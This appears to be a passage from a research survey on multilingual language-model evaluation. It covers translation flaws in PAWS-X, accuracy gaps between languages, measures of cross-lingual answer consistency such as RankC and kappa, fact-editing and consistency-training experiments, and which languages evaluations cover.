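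### When an English label no longer fits

In the first sentence of one English pair, Derek must become a vampire attacker to defeat Slovak. In the second, he must defeat a vampire assassin to become Slovak, so the two are clearly not paraphrases. The German version has the name *Slovak* in the first sentence and *Slowake*, a man from Slovakia, in the second. In Chinese, Derek must defeat the country of Slovakia in one sentence and become a Slovak in the other. The label is still correct, but the translated pairs no longer test quite the same thing, because a model could reject them based on the different names without working out who defeats whom.

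Names can cause bigger problems when the correct label is "paraphrase". In another English pair, both sentences say that the Four Rivers and Audubon councils merged to form the Shawnee Trails Council. In the Chinese version, one sentence keeps all three names in English, while the other uses Chinese names, with "Four Rivers" translated by meaning and "Audubon" by sound. A Chinese speaker who can't match the Chinese names with the English ones might reasonably answer that the sentences differ in meaning, and that answer would be marked wrong.

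This problem probably affects Chinese, Japanese and Korean more than French or Spanish, because translators into French or Spanish can usually leave an English name as it is. It could therefore widen the gap between English and the three Asian languages. Yang and colleagues examined pairs that their best model got right in only about half of the languages and found that inconsistent names were one of the causes, but they didn't count these cases.

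A later result suggests that the effect is limited. Fedorova and Musatow (2024), in *Cross-lingual paraphrase identification*, trained a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists. It scored 78.3% when both sentences were in the same language and 77.4% when they were in different languages, where names often take different forms. However, they started from a model that specialises in matching translations, and they report only averages across languages.

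Some labels were already wrong in English. One pair is labeled "paraphrase" even though "Sarah married Lea Thomas Wright Hill" in the first sentence and Thomas Wright Hill married Sarah Lea in the second. The best model got this pair and 31 other test pairs wrong in all seven languages. Such errors lower every language's score by a similar amount, so they have little effect on the gaps between languages.

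### Fine-tuning on English pairs

Yang and colleagues tested mBERT with zero-shot transfer, translate-test and two forms of translate-train, one with a separate model for each language and the other with a single model for all seven languages.

| Method | English | French | Spanish | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | 93.5% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 82.2% | 75.8% | 70.5% | 71.7% |
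| Translate-test | – | 88.7% | 89.3% | 88.4% | 79.3% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| Translate-train | – | 89.3% | 89.0% | 85.3% | 82.3% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| All languages together | 93.8% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 83.1% | 83.9% |

Training only on English left a gap of 23 points between English and Japanese. Training on all the languages together reduced it to 10.7 points. A model that ignores word order scored between 48% and 57% in every language, so comparing vocabulary still isn't enough to solve the translated pairs.

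mT5 later raised the scores without removing the pattern. In these results from Xue and colleagues, all the models were fine-tuned on English pairs only, except in the last row, where the training data also included machine translations.

| Model | English | French | Spanish | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (300 million parameters) | 92.2% | 86.6% | 86.1% | 86.2% | 77.9% | 74.7% | 73.5% |
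| Base (580 million) | 95.4% | 91.2% | 89.6% | 89.4% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.5% |
| Large (1.2 billion) | 96.1% | 92.7% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 84.7% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| XL (3.7 billion) | 96.0% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 83.6% | 83.1% |
| XXL (13 billion) | 96.3% | 92.7% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 87.2% | 84.5% | 83.9% |
| XXL, with translated training data | 96.1% | 94.2% | 93.6% | 92.9% | 89.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% |

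From the smallest model to the largest, the accuracy gap between English and Korean shrank from 18.7 to 12.4 points, and the share of above-chance accuracy retained in Korean rose from 56% to 73%. But the ratio of Korean to English error rates grew from 3.4 to 4.4, because errors fell by a larger proportion in English. The largest model is wrong on 3.7% of English pairs and 16.1% of Korean ones.

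English accuracy has little room to rise. In PAWS, individual raters agreed with the majority on about 95% to 97% of pairs, so a model's 96% is close to what people achieve. This helps explain why the gap between languages, in percentage points, narrowed as mT5 grew, while the gap on WinoGrande widened as Qwen2.5 grew.

Translated training data reduced the largest model's biggest gap to 9.1 points, between English and Japanese. It lowered the smallest model's scores in every language. That model's biggest gap still narrowed, from 18.7 to 16.2 points, but only because its English score fell more (from 92.2% to 87.9%) than its Korean score. A small model may not have enough capacity to learn the task in seven languages at once.

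### Why Chinese, Japanese and Korean score lower

Yang and colleagues offered two explanations for the lower scores in these languages. One is that their translation system worked better between English and other European languages. This can account for some of the gap under translate-train and translate-test, but not the gap under zero-shot transfer, which uses no machine translation and has the largest gaps.

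Their other explanation is that Chinese, Japanese and Korean differ more from English in grammar and vocabulary. The zero-shot results fit this, since what a model learns about English word order should be more useful in French than in Japanese. But the three languages also differ from French in script, how translators treat names and how much training text they have.

The amount of training text doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gaps. Japanese had more pages in mT5's training corpus than Chinese, and over five times as many as Korean, yet the largest mT5 model scored 87.2% in Chinese, 84.5% in Japanese and 83.9% in Korean. mBERT was trained on Wikipedia, which *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU* (Kunz and Holmström, 2024) estimates has about 1.4 million articles in Japanese and 1.9 million in Spanish. That difference is modest compared with the gap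 between mBERT's zero-shot scores, which were 70.5% in Japanese and 86.0% in Spanish.

Kunz and Holmström's experiment supports the same conclusion. They used adapters, small modules added to a model and trained separately on text in one language. After training the models on English paraphrases, they replaced the English adapter with a Japanese one. This made almost no difference to the average Japanese scores over five runs, which went from 69.2% to 69.7% for a small version of XLM-R and from 69.9% to 69.7% for mBERT. However, the adapter's Japanese text came from Wikipedia, which mBERT had already been trained on, so other text might have helped more.

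The translate-test results show that a model's errors are hard to separate from flaws in the test. The English-trained model scored 93.5% on the original English pairs, but 72.6% after people had translated them into Korean and a machine had translated them back. Some of the meaning was lost, but the scores don't show whether the human translators or the 2019 translation system lost it. Repeating the experiment with a current translation system would help show how much of the gap comes from the test.

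### Prompted models that guess

Prompted models did far worse than fine-tuned ones. Shliazhko and colleagues report these averages over languages:

| Model | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 53.1% | 51.3% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| mGPT 13B | 51.5% | 50.6% | 51.6% | 55.1% |
| XGLM 1.7B | 50.3% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 44.2% |
| XGLM 7.5B | 50.1% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 44.9% |

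A model can get any score from 45.4% to 54.6% without comparing the sentences at all. If it answers "yes" to a share y of the pairs, regardless of what they mean, its expected accuracy is

0.454 · y + 0.546 · (1 − y) = 0.546 − 0.092 · y

Always answering "yes" gives 45.4%, which is close to XGLM's scores with worked examples. The examples may simply have made the model more likely to answer "yes". The highest score in the table, 55.1%, is half a point above the score for always answering "no".

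Such numbers can't show a language gap, since a model that always answers "no" in one language and "yes" in another would have a difference of 9.2 points between the two. Shliazhko and colleagues mention that accuracy was highest in English on every task, but on PAWS-X this kind of constant answering could be the reason. They also couldn't reproduce XGLM's published PAWS-X scores, probably because they translated the prompts differently.

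The smallest mT5 scored 92.2% in English with far fewer parameters than the large prompted models, but it was trained on 49,401 labelled pairs. Such pairs teach a model what the question is and how strict the raters were, so the prompted models' low scores don't mean that they understood less. BLOOMZ and mT0 had a similar advantage to mT5's, because their instruction training included PAWS-X.

### Later prompted models

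GPT-3.5, the family of OpenAI models behind the first ChatGPT, did better than chance, but its gaps between languages depended on the prompt. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Languages Are Created Equal in LLMs*, asked two of these models, in English, whether one sentence paraphrased the other, both with no worked examples and with five.

| Model | Examples | English | French | Spanish | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
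|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0 | 53.3% | 50.8% | 53.0% | 52.9% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5 | 77.8% | 72.5% | 71.7% | 70.6% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0 | 73.6% | 68.4% | 69.6% | 68.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% | 55.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 5 | 65.9% | 66.6% | 68.2% | 70.3% | 64.1% | 65.6% | 64.0% |

Adding five examples to the prompt widened the gap between English and Korean from 3.0 to 17.3 points for text-davinci-003, but narrowed it from 17.9 to 1.9 points for gpt-3.5-turbo, partly because the English score fell by almost 8 points. A researcher who tried only one prompt could have found a large gap or almost none for either model.

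Huang and colleagues also calculated a "democratization score" to measure fairness between languages, dividing a model's average score over languages by its score in its best language. Without examples, text-davinci-003 got 97.1%, the highest value for PAWS-X in the study, because in all seven languages it did no better than always answering "no". With a longer prompt, which included instructions to restate the sentences in English and reason step by step, it improved in every language, but most in English, so its democratization score fell to 88.4%.

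The same longer prompt lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's average from 65.5% to 63.6%. Huang and colleagues suspect that restating the sentences sometimes changed their meaning. PAWS-X would be especially sensitive to this, since a small change in word order can reverse the correct answer.

GPT-4 scored 76.2% in English and 69.9% in Korean, according to results from a 2023 benchmark reanalysed in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025). This 6.3-point gap is about half that of the largest mT5, but mT5 scored 83.9% in its weakest language, well above GPT-4's score in English. GPT-4's smaller gap therefore doesn't make it better for Korean speakers. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) found a similar order in several other prompted models, with English first, then the languages in Latin script, then the rest. It could not rule out that the models had seen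 the test during training.

Hu and colleagues wanted to compare models across 11 tests with different languages and levels of difficulty. They model each score as a sum:

score = μ + α(language) + β(test) + u(model) + ε

Here μ is a constant, α is the effect of the language, β the effect of the test, u the effect of the model, and ε what remains. Together, μ, α and β give the score expected of a typical model. Hu and colleagues divide each actual score by this expected score and measure how much the ratio varies for each model. GPT-4's ratio varied more than those of fine-tuned mBERT and mT5-Base, although GPT-4 did better overall.

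On PAWS-X alone, the comparison is reversed, since mT5-Base has a gap of 16.9 points between English and Korean. One reason may be that Hu and colleagues calculate the variation over all combinations of language and test. A model that scores high on one test and low on another will look uneven even if its scores on each test are the same in every language. The calculation also assumes that a language has the same effect on every test, so it can't distinguish a model's weakness in Chinese from a problem with the Chinese version of one test, such as the untranslated council names.

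*Beyond BLEU* (2026) uses PAWS-X to check methods for comparing the meaning of two texts. One method, based on questions and answers, uses Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from 2024. In English, it gave a paraphrase a higher score than a non-paraphrase 87.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was about 85% in German, French and Spanish, 81.8% in Chinese, 79.5% in Japanese and 79.0% in Korean. The languages come in much the same order as in 2019, although these figures are not accuracies and they describe the whole method, not just the model.

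The study also tested BLEU, a standard translation score that counts the word sequences two texts share. BLEU picked out the paraphrase 70.5% of the time in English but only 53.4% in Korean. *Beyond BLEU* attributes the low Korean figure to splitting the text into single characters. Still, shared word sequences help identify the paraphrase in the English pairs and hardly at all in the Korean ones. A model that uses this clue would score higher in English even if it understood both languages equally well.

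All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how large the gap is for a 2026 assistant.

### What seven well-resourced languages can show

All seven languages in PAWS-X have a lot of digital text. Korean has the least of the seven in mT5's training corpus, with 26 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for Swahili and 50 million for Yoruba. PAWS-X can therefore show that a large amount of text doesn't guarantee a small gap, but not what happens when text is scarce.

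The largest mT5 averages 90.0% over the seven languages, but four of these, including English, are European languages that use the same alphabet. It averages 92.7% in the other three, French, Spanish and German, and 85.2% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

Languages with less training text than Korean may have larger gaps, but not necessarily, because grammar, script and the quality of the translated test matter too, and a low-resource language may be closer to English than Korean is. XNLI, the inference test, gives some idea of what a narrow choice of languages can miss. The largest mT5, fine-tuned only on English data, scored 91.6% on XNLI in English. Among the languages that XNLI shares with PAWS-X, its lowest score was 83.6%, in Chinese, a gap of 8.0 points. XNLI also includes Swahili and Urdu, where the model scored 80.3% and 79.8%, which raises the largest gap to 11.8 points.

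## Whether a model gives the same answer in every language

Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer, right or wrong, to the same question in different languages. On PAWS-X, the largest mT5 model scored 84.5% in Japanese and 83.9% in Korean, but these scores don't show whether it got the same pairs right in both languages. Its answers could have differed on anywhere from less than 1% to almost a third of the pairs.

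Consistency differs from accuracy because making the same mistake in every language counts as agreement. A model that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital in every language is consistent on that question. Researchers can measure consistency without knowing the correct answers.

Models can also be inconsistent within one language. "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" and "Who is the author of *Hamlet*?" should get the same answer, but small changes of wording often change the answer. Fierro and Søgaard (2022) measured this separately for each language in mParaRel, a multilingual set of reworded factual statements. They found poor consistency in every language, as Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) report in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. Translating a question also rewords it, and a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice.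 If a model's English and German answers differ, the cause can therefore be the language, the wording or chance.

### How accuracy limits agreement

Suppose a model answers two-option questions with accuracy a in one language and b in another, and let x be the share it gets right in both. Then it gets a − x right only in the first language, b − x only in the second, and 1 − a − b + x wrong in both. With two options, two wrong answers are the same answer, so

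agreement = x + (1 − a − b + x) = 1 − a − b + 2x

The share x can't be larger than the smaller of a and b, so agreement is at most 1 − |a − b|. If a + b is greater than 1, x must be at least a + b − 1, because otherwise the share wrong in both languages would be negative. Agreement is therefore at least a + b − 1. The table gives these limits for two cases, and the agreement expected if errors in the two languages were independent.

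| | Accuracies | Lowest agreement | Independent errors | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mT5 on PAWS-X, English and Korean | 96.3% and 83.9% | 80% | 81% | 88% |
| A model close to guessing | 55% and 55% | 10% | 51% | 100% |

The accuracies determine agreement to within 8 points in the first case but barely constrain it in the second, even though the language gap there is zero. The limits also hold for questions with more than two options, as long as a + b is greater than 1.

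Yang and colleagues compared their best model's answers to each PAWS-X pair across the dataset's seven languages. The model, an mBERT trained on all seven at once, was right in every language on 61.7% of pairs and wrong in every language on 1.6%. On the remaining 36.7%, its answer changed with the language, even though its accuracy was at least 83% in each one.

If the model's errors had been independent across languages, it would have been right in all seven on about 41% of pairs, the product of its seven accuracies. The highest possible share was 83.1%, its accuracy in Japanese, its weakest language. The errors clearly overlapped, but that doesn't prove that the model applied the same understanding in each language, because seven separate models, each trained on one language, would also tend to fail on the same hard or mislabelled pairs.

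### Other ways to measure consistency

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions that get the same answer in both languages. An alternative, the overlap of correct answers, leaves out shared mistakes:

overlap = questions right in both languages / questions right in at least one

Jiang and colleagues applied this overlap measure to mBERT's factual knowledge in 2020. The highest overlap they found was 34%, between English and Dutch. The measure still depends on accuracy, because the overlap between two languages can't exceed the lower language's accuracy divided by the higher's.

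Qi and colleagues wanted a measure that would not depend on accuracy. Their RankC compares how a model ranks all the candidate answers to a question, not only its first choice. For a question with N candidates, let P@j be the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. The score for the question is a weighted average:

score = w₁ · P@1 + w₂ · P@2 + … + w_N · P@N, where w_j = e^(N−j) / (e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + e⁰)

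RankC is the average score over all questions. In the researchers' example, a model asked in English to name the original language of *The Godfather* ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian, but it swaps the last two when asked in Spanish.

| j | Top j in common | P@j | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian | 1/2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | all three | 1 | 0.09 |

The score is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88. Most of the score comes from the model putting Italian first both times, although the test counts that answer as wrong.

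With ten candidates, RankC's first weight is 0.63, so a model that always has the same first choice in both languages scores at least 63%. Two independent random rankings would score about 16%, because they share j/10 of their top j candidates on average. With four candidates, random rankings would score about 38%. RankC scores from tests with different numbers of candidates are therefore not comparable.

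Chance-corrected agreement, usually Cohen's kappa, deals with models that favour one answer. If A is the observed agreement, and C is the agreement to expect from how often the model picks each option in each language, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Suppose a model gives the same answer in two languages to 84% of yes-or-no questions. If it says "yes" half the time in each language, the agreement expected by chance (C) is 50% and κ is 0.68. If it says "yes" 90% of the time in each, C is 82% and κ is only 0.11, because nearly all the agreement comes from how often it says "yes". If it always says "yes", C is 100% and κ is undefined, which is reasonable because such answers are no evidence of consistent understanding.

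### Factual knowledge in XLM-R, mT5 and BLOOM

Qi and colleagues needed the same questions in every language to apply RankC, so they took two existing collections of factual statements and kept only the items available in all languages. One version of the resulting dataset, BMLAMA, has 6,792 statements in 17 languages, and the other has 3,070 in 53. Each statement has a gap, as in "Steve Jobs worked for …", and about ten candidates to fill it. The table shows averages for the 17-language version.

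| Model | Accuracy | RankC |
|---|---|---|
| mT5-Large | 33.4% | 32.3% |
| XLM-R-Large | 32.5% | 32.0% |
| Llama 7B | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 27.8% | 26.3% |
| BLOOM 3B | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 23.9% | 24.3% |
| BLOOM 1.1B | 22.9% | 23.9% |
| BLOOM 560M | 21.1% | 23.1% |

All nine models are much closer to the score for random rankings than to the 63% mark. Qi and colleagues conclude that consistency hardly improves with size, since RankC rose by only 2 points between the smallest BLOOM model and the one with 3 billion parameters. But accuracy rose by only 5 points, so these models didn't improve much on either measure.

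The table also casts doubt on the claim that RankC is independent of accuracy, because the nine models come in the same order on both measures. This would be expected if models give the same answer in different languages mainly for facts they know. RankC did, however, identify several highly consistent language pairs that the overlap of correct answers had missed because accuracy in one of the languages was low.

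Consistency was highest among European languages in Latin script, and between these and Vietnamese or Turkish. It was also high between Russian and Ukrainian. The best predictor of consistency was how many tokens two languages share. Across the 53 languages, the correlation between shared tokens and RankC was 0.61 to 0.65 when the researchers counted tokens in a separate set of translated texts. The correlation between family relationship and RankC was 0.28 to 0.40. Answers could differ on single facts even between closely related languages. When asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM 3B answered London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian.

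Qi and colleagues suspect that facts spread between languages mostly through shared tokens rather than through a deeper representation of meaning. The correlation fits this, but other explanations are possible, because languages that share many tokens also tend to share script, loanwords and subject matter, and names like "Microsoft" look the same in all of them.

### Changing a fact in one language

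Qi and colleagues ran a small experiment that tested more directly whether languages share stored facts. They used ROME, a method that changes a few weights in the part of the network where a fact appears to be stored. They edited BLOOM 3B so that it would complete the English statement "Steve Jobs worked for …" with "Microsoft", then compared the model's scores for "Apple" and "Microsoft" in five languages. The table shows Apple's share of the combined score.

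| Language | RankC with English | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 95% | 19% |
| Spanish | 52% | 93% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 49% | 99% | 24% |
| Hungarian | 26% | 95% | 81% |
| Greek | 24% | 99% | 91% |

The false fact replaced the true one in Spanish and Vietnamese but not in Hungarian or Greek. Five other edits gave the same pattern. The names were written the same way in all five languages, so their written form can't explain the result. This model therefore seems to use some of the same weights for these facts in English, Spanish and Vietnamese.

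However, BLOOM's developers included Spanish and Vietnamese in its training text and left out Hungarian and Greek. The experiment may therefore show the difference between languages the model was meant to learn and those it picked up by accident. Six edits to one model are also too few to show how most facts are stored.

### GPT-3.5 and its own translations

A model may answer differently in German because the German question has a slightly different meaning. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) tried to rule this out in *From Form(s) to Meaning* by having the model translate the questions itself. If it regards two versions as equivalent, they reasoned, it should give them the same answer. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo as follows:

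1. The model answered the questions in English.
2. It translated them into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, and also reworded them in English.
3. It answered each new version.
4. The researchers compared these answers with the original English ones.

They also ran the English questions twice to see how much the answers varied by chance.

The questions included 500 about the cities where companies have their headquarters. The two identical English runs agreed on 97.4% of these. The reworded English version agreed with the original on 91.2%, the German, Italian and Dutch versions on between 86.4% and 89.4%, and the Swedish version on 84.8%. Rewording the question in English thus caused a large part of the disagreement that one might otherwise blame on language. However, the test used only one rewording, so the comparison depends on how well that version happened to work.

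Agreement was lower on harder facts. For medal winners in Olympic downhill skiing, accuracy was below 38% in every version. Two English runs agreed on 88.9% of these answers, but English and Swedish agreed on only 59.8%. Some of the recorded disagreements were only differences in spelling, such as "Valeriy Borzov" and "Valeri Borzov", or "Dublin" and the Italian "Dublino".

Ohmer and colleagues also used four established tests, including PAWS, the English original of PAWS-X. GPT-3.5 scored 75.6% on the original English version. The table shows how often its answers to the other versions matched its answers to the original, and the limits that the accuracies place on this agreement.

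| Version | Accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 67.6% | 43.2% | 92.0% | 76.5% |
| German | 64.3% | 39.9% | 88.7% | 74.7% |
| Italian | 75.1% | 50.7% | 99.5% | 82.2% |
| Dutch | 71.9% | 47.5% | 96.3% | 82.4% |
| Swedish | 55.9% | 31.5% | 80.3% | 67.9% |

The Italian version is the clearest case. The model's accuracy was almost the same as in English, but its answers differed on 17.8% of the pairs, compared with 4.8% between two identical English runs.

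The model gave the same answer more often when the sentences were translated into Italian or Dutch than when they were reworded in English. This may be specific to PAWS, because rewording both sentences of a pair can easily remove the difference between them.

The researchers translated the instructions and the sentences separately to find out which caused the disagreement. On XNLI, the inference test, translating only the instructions into German reduced agreement to 57.9%, while translating only the sentences left it at 88.5%. On Belebele, a reading test with simple instructions, agreement was higher when only the instructions were translated (94.1%) than when only the sentences were (84.7%). A low consistency score can therefore result from the model misinterpreting the task in one language, even if it processes the text correctly.

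Poor translation seems to explain little of the disagreement between a model's answers in different languages. Native speakers found the translated instructions largely correct, and restricting the comparison to the best translations made no significant difference. When Ohmer and colleagues replaced the model's translations of the test items with human ones, agreement fell in six of seven cases, by up to 5.2 points.

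The model was always more consistent on questions it had answered correctly in English. Ohmer and colleagues take this as a sign that it often worked out the right answer separately in each language. But by their figures, it also repeated about 65% of its English mistakes on PAWS in Italian, compared with the 25% expected if errors in the two languages were independent. Some of these mistakes may come from faulty labels or especially hard pairs.

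GPT-3.5 also answered factual questions more accurately in the language of the country they concerned. For instance, its accuracy on the birth years of Dutch writers was almost 4 points higher in Dutch than its average across the languages. The effect was significant overall but absent for Italian writers. In 2022 Yin and colleagues found that the best language for questions about a country is often not its own, so the advantage of the local language may depend on the model and the type of question.

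### Agreement across 61 languages

Han and colleagues measured consistency on MuBench, their collection of tests in 61 languages. They use raw agreement rather than RankC because RankC also gives weight to the model's lower-ranked answers, and on a question like "What is the capital of China?" only the first choice matters to a user. The table shows average accuracy, then average agreement over all pairs of languages. MultiNLI tests inference and has three options per question, while MMLU tests school and professional knowledge and has four.

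| Model | MultiNLI | BMLAMA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% / 74.6% | 66.9% / 66.2% | 70.0% / 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.5% / 84.7% | 52.9% / 50.2% | 36.3% / 53.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.1% / 77.4% | 61.7% / 61.0% | 36.5% / 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 35.1% / 43.0% | 26.4% / 27.9% | 26.3% / 47.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.7% / 86.2% | 41.7% / 40.6% | 26.6% / 52.8% |

On BMLAMA, agreement is close to accuracy for all five models. On MultiNLI, the smallest Gemma model has the highest agreement in the table, but its accuracy is no better than guessing. It must be giving nearly the same answer to most questions, regardless of their content. Chance-corrected agreement would show this. Han and colleagues' correction, which divides agreement by accuracy, instead widens the small Gemma's lead, giving it 2.6 and Qwen2.5 72B 1.0. But they introduced this correction to compare pairs of languages within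 one model on BMLAMA.

MMLU has a similar problem. The two smallest models score about 26%, where guessing would give 25%, but they give the same answer across languages about half the time. Independent guesses in each language would match only about 25% of the time. The models probably favour certain options for reasons unrelated to the question, such as length, which translation tends to preserve. Some of Gemma 3 27B's consistency on MMLU may also come from such preferences. On two harder tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, GPT-4o was less consistent than Gemma. Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's correct answers overlap less between languages, but this is hard to accept because a model that favours certain options regardless of the question would also look more consistent.

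The pattern across languages is more reliable because it was similar in different models. Agreement relative to accuracy was high within language families such as Romance, Slavic and Dravidian, and exceptionally high between Croatian and Serbian. In most models, answers in other languages also agreed more with the English answers than with each other.

### Improving consistency without just improving accuracy

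A more accurate model will usually be more consistent, since correct answers match. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) separate accuracy from consistency in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. They sort each pair of answers from a baseline method into one of three groups (both correct, one correct, neither correct) and record how often the paired answers in each group agree. They then calculate how consistent a new method would be if only the group sizes had changed.

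Here is an invented example:

| | Both correct | One correct | Neither correct | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the group, baseline | 100% | 0% | 40% | |
| Share of pairs, baseline | 50% | 20% | 30% | 62% |
| Share of pairs, new method | 65% | 15% | 20% | 73% expected |

If the new method actually reaches 79%, 11 of the 17 points gained come from accuracy and the other 6 do not. This breakdown is useful for open questions, where two wrong answers can differ. It adds no information on a two-option test, because the three groups fully determine agreement there.

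Diskind and colleagues applied this to prompting by instructing models to translate a question into another language, answer it in that language and translate the answer back. In one version, the model chose the language, and in another, it tried a fixed set of languages and took the majority answer. The six models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which dates from November 2025.

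On CLIKE, a set of general facts in 13 languages, accuracy rose from 54.6% with direct questions to 70.6% when the model chose the language and 72.3% with the majority answer across languages. Consistency rose by 4.3 and 6 points more, respectively, than the gains in accuracy could explain. With the majority answer, some of that extra consistency comes from the method itself. If the model answers in the same languages regardless of which one the user writes in, the majority comes from much the same answers each time.

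The results also suggest that many inconsistent answers occur because models have trouble retrieving facts they have learned. When models answered in all the languages, at least one answer was correct for 86.3% of questions. Some of these will be lucky guesses, since 13 attempts in the user's own language also produced at least one correct answer for 76.1% of questions. The difference of about 10 percentage points is better evidence that some facts are easier to retrieve in another language.

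### Training a model to agree with itself

Prompting in several languages makes every answer slower and more expensive. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, instead train the model to answer consistently across languages. Their method, direct consistency optimization, needs translated questions and candidate answers but doesn't need to know which answers are correct.

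The training target for each language multiplies the model's original probabilities in that language by its probabilities for the translated question. If p₁ and p₂ are the original probabilities of an answer in the two languages, the new ones are proportional to

p₁ · p₂^β₁ in the first language and p₂ · p₁^β₂ in the second

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Italy?" In English, the model gives Rome 80% and Paris 20%, and in Swahili it gives Rome 40% and Paris 60%. With both values of β at 1, the products are 0.32 and 0.12, which normalize to a target of 73% for Rome and 27% for Paris in both languages. The language in which the model is more confident has more influence on the target, which usually helps because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. But if a model is confidently wrong in English, the method will spread the mistake.

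Liu and colleagues trained models on English and one other language at a time. The table shows the average changes on MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU.

| Model | RankC before | Change in RankC | Change in English accuracy | Change in accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.6% | +12.6 points | +1.6 | +8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | +12.1 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% | +7.2 | −0.9 | +1.4 |
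| Aya Expanse 8B | 72.2% | +5.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.1% | +4.8 | +0.1 | +1.7 |

Accuracy hardly changed for Gemma and Aya, so their results are the best evidence that the training affects consistency itself. On BMLAMA, RankC rose by 12 to 17 points, and accuracy in the other languages rose by 12 to 18 points.

Some of the gains may have little to do with knowledge. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on only 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, and its accuracy on college maths in languages other than English rose by 12 points. Microeconomics questions are unlikely to have taught it that much maths, so the training may have made it better at picking an option in those languages.

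The Swahili experiment shows why consistency alone is a risky target. Most of the models were guessing on MMMLU in Swahili, and the researchers varied β to control which language adapted to the other.

| Setting | RankC | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | – | – |
| Equal influence | 59.2% | −4.8 points | +2.3 |
| English adapts to Swahili | 59.5% | −11.7 | +0.2 |
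| Swahili adapts to English | 56.6% | slightly higher | +4.2 |

The setting with the highest consistency, as measured by RankC, was the worst for users, because the model had become more consistent by getting worse in English. The setting that helped Swahili most had the smallest gain in consistency.

Liu and colleagues also tried a related method on maths problems that the model had to solve in free text. The overlap of correct answers between English and Chinese rose from 84.7% to 86.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 87.7% to 89.2% for Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy also rose, which alone would have increased the overlap by about 3.3 and 2.4 points if errors had been independent. These results are therefore not evidence that consistency improved beyond what the gain in accuracy would explain.

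Others have tried to make a model's answers match across languages by altering its internal activations while it runs. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers have tested these methods only on small datasets and a handful of models.

### Whether answers should always match

Most of this research treats inconsistency as a fault. Qi and colleagues argue that knowing a fact means knowing it regardless of the question's wording, and that users should have a similar experience in every language. Diskind and colleagues add that consistent behaviour is valuable apart from accuracy, because developers can build on it.

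These arguments are convincing for questions with one correct answer, like the capital of China, but weaker when the answer depends on where the user lives. Someone who asks in Japanese which number to call in an emergency probably needs a different answer from someone who asks in Italian. The same applies to questions about whether a medicine requires a prescription or how to address a teacher politely. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures, and ask researchers to distinguish those differences from errors.

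Their training method combines the model's answers in two languages whether the question is about chemistry or etiquette, so its safety depends on which training questions are chosen. Han and colleagues removed culturally sensitive items from MuBench, which makes its consistency scores easier to interpret but leaves out the questions on which the two sides disagree.

Language is also a poor guide to where someone lives. Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries, and many Portuguese speakers live outside Portugal and Brazil. A model that assumes a country from the language will often be wrong. It could instead ask where the user is, or state which country its answer applies to. A fair test would name the country in the question and expect the same answer in every language, because without the country, two different answers may both be right.

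Consistency across languages is easier to defend when the potential harm doesn't depend on the user's country, as with requests for help making a poison. Even then, consistent answers don't show that a model is safe, because it could be helping with such requests in every language.

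## Coverage: what tested languages say about untested ones

An evaluation covers the languages it tests and any others to which researchers can justifiably extend its results. Coverage also depends on the question. For example, mGPT has perplexity scores for all 61 of its training languages, but these are no evidence of whether it would refuse a dangerous request in each of them.

### Languages trained on, supported and tested

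The developers' public description of mGPT, ai-forever's *Multilingual GPT model*, lists 61 supported languages. They are the same 61 languages as in the training text, so "supported" means only that the developers trained the model on them. The numbers are smaller for most of the tests that Shliazhko and colleagues ran:

| | Languages |
|---|---|
| Training text | 61 |
| Perplexity | 61 |
| Language tasks of any kind | 33 |
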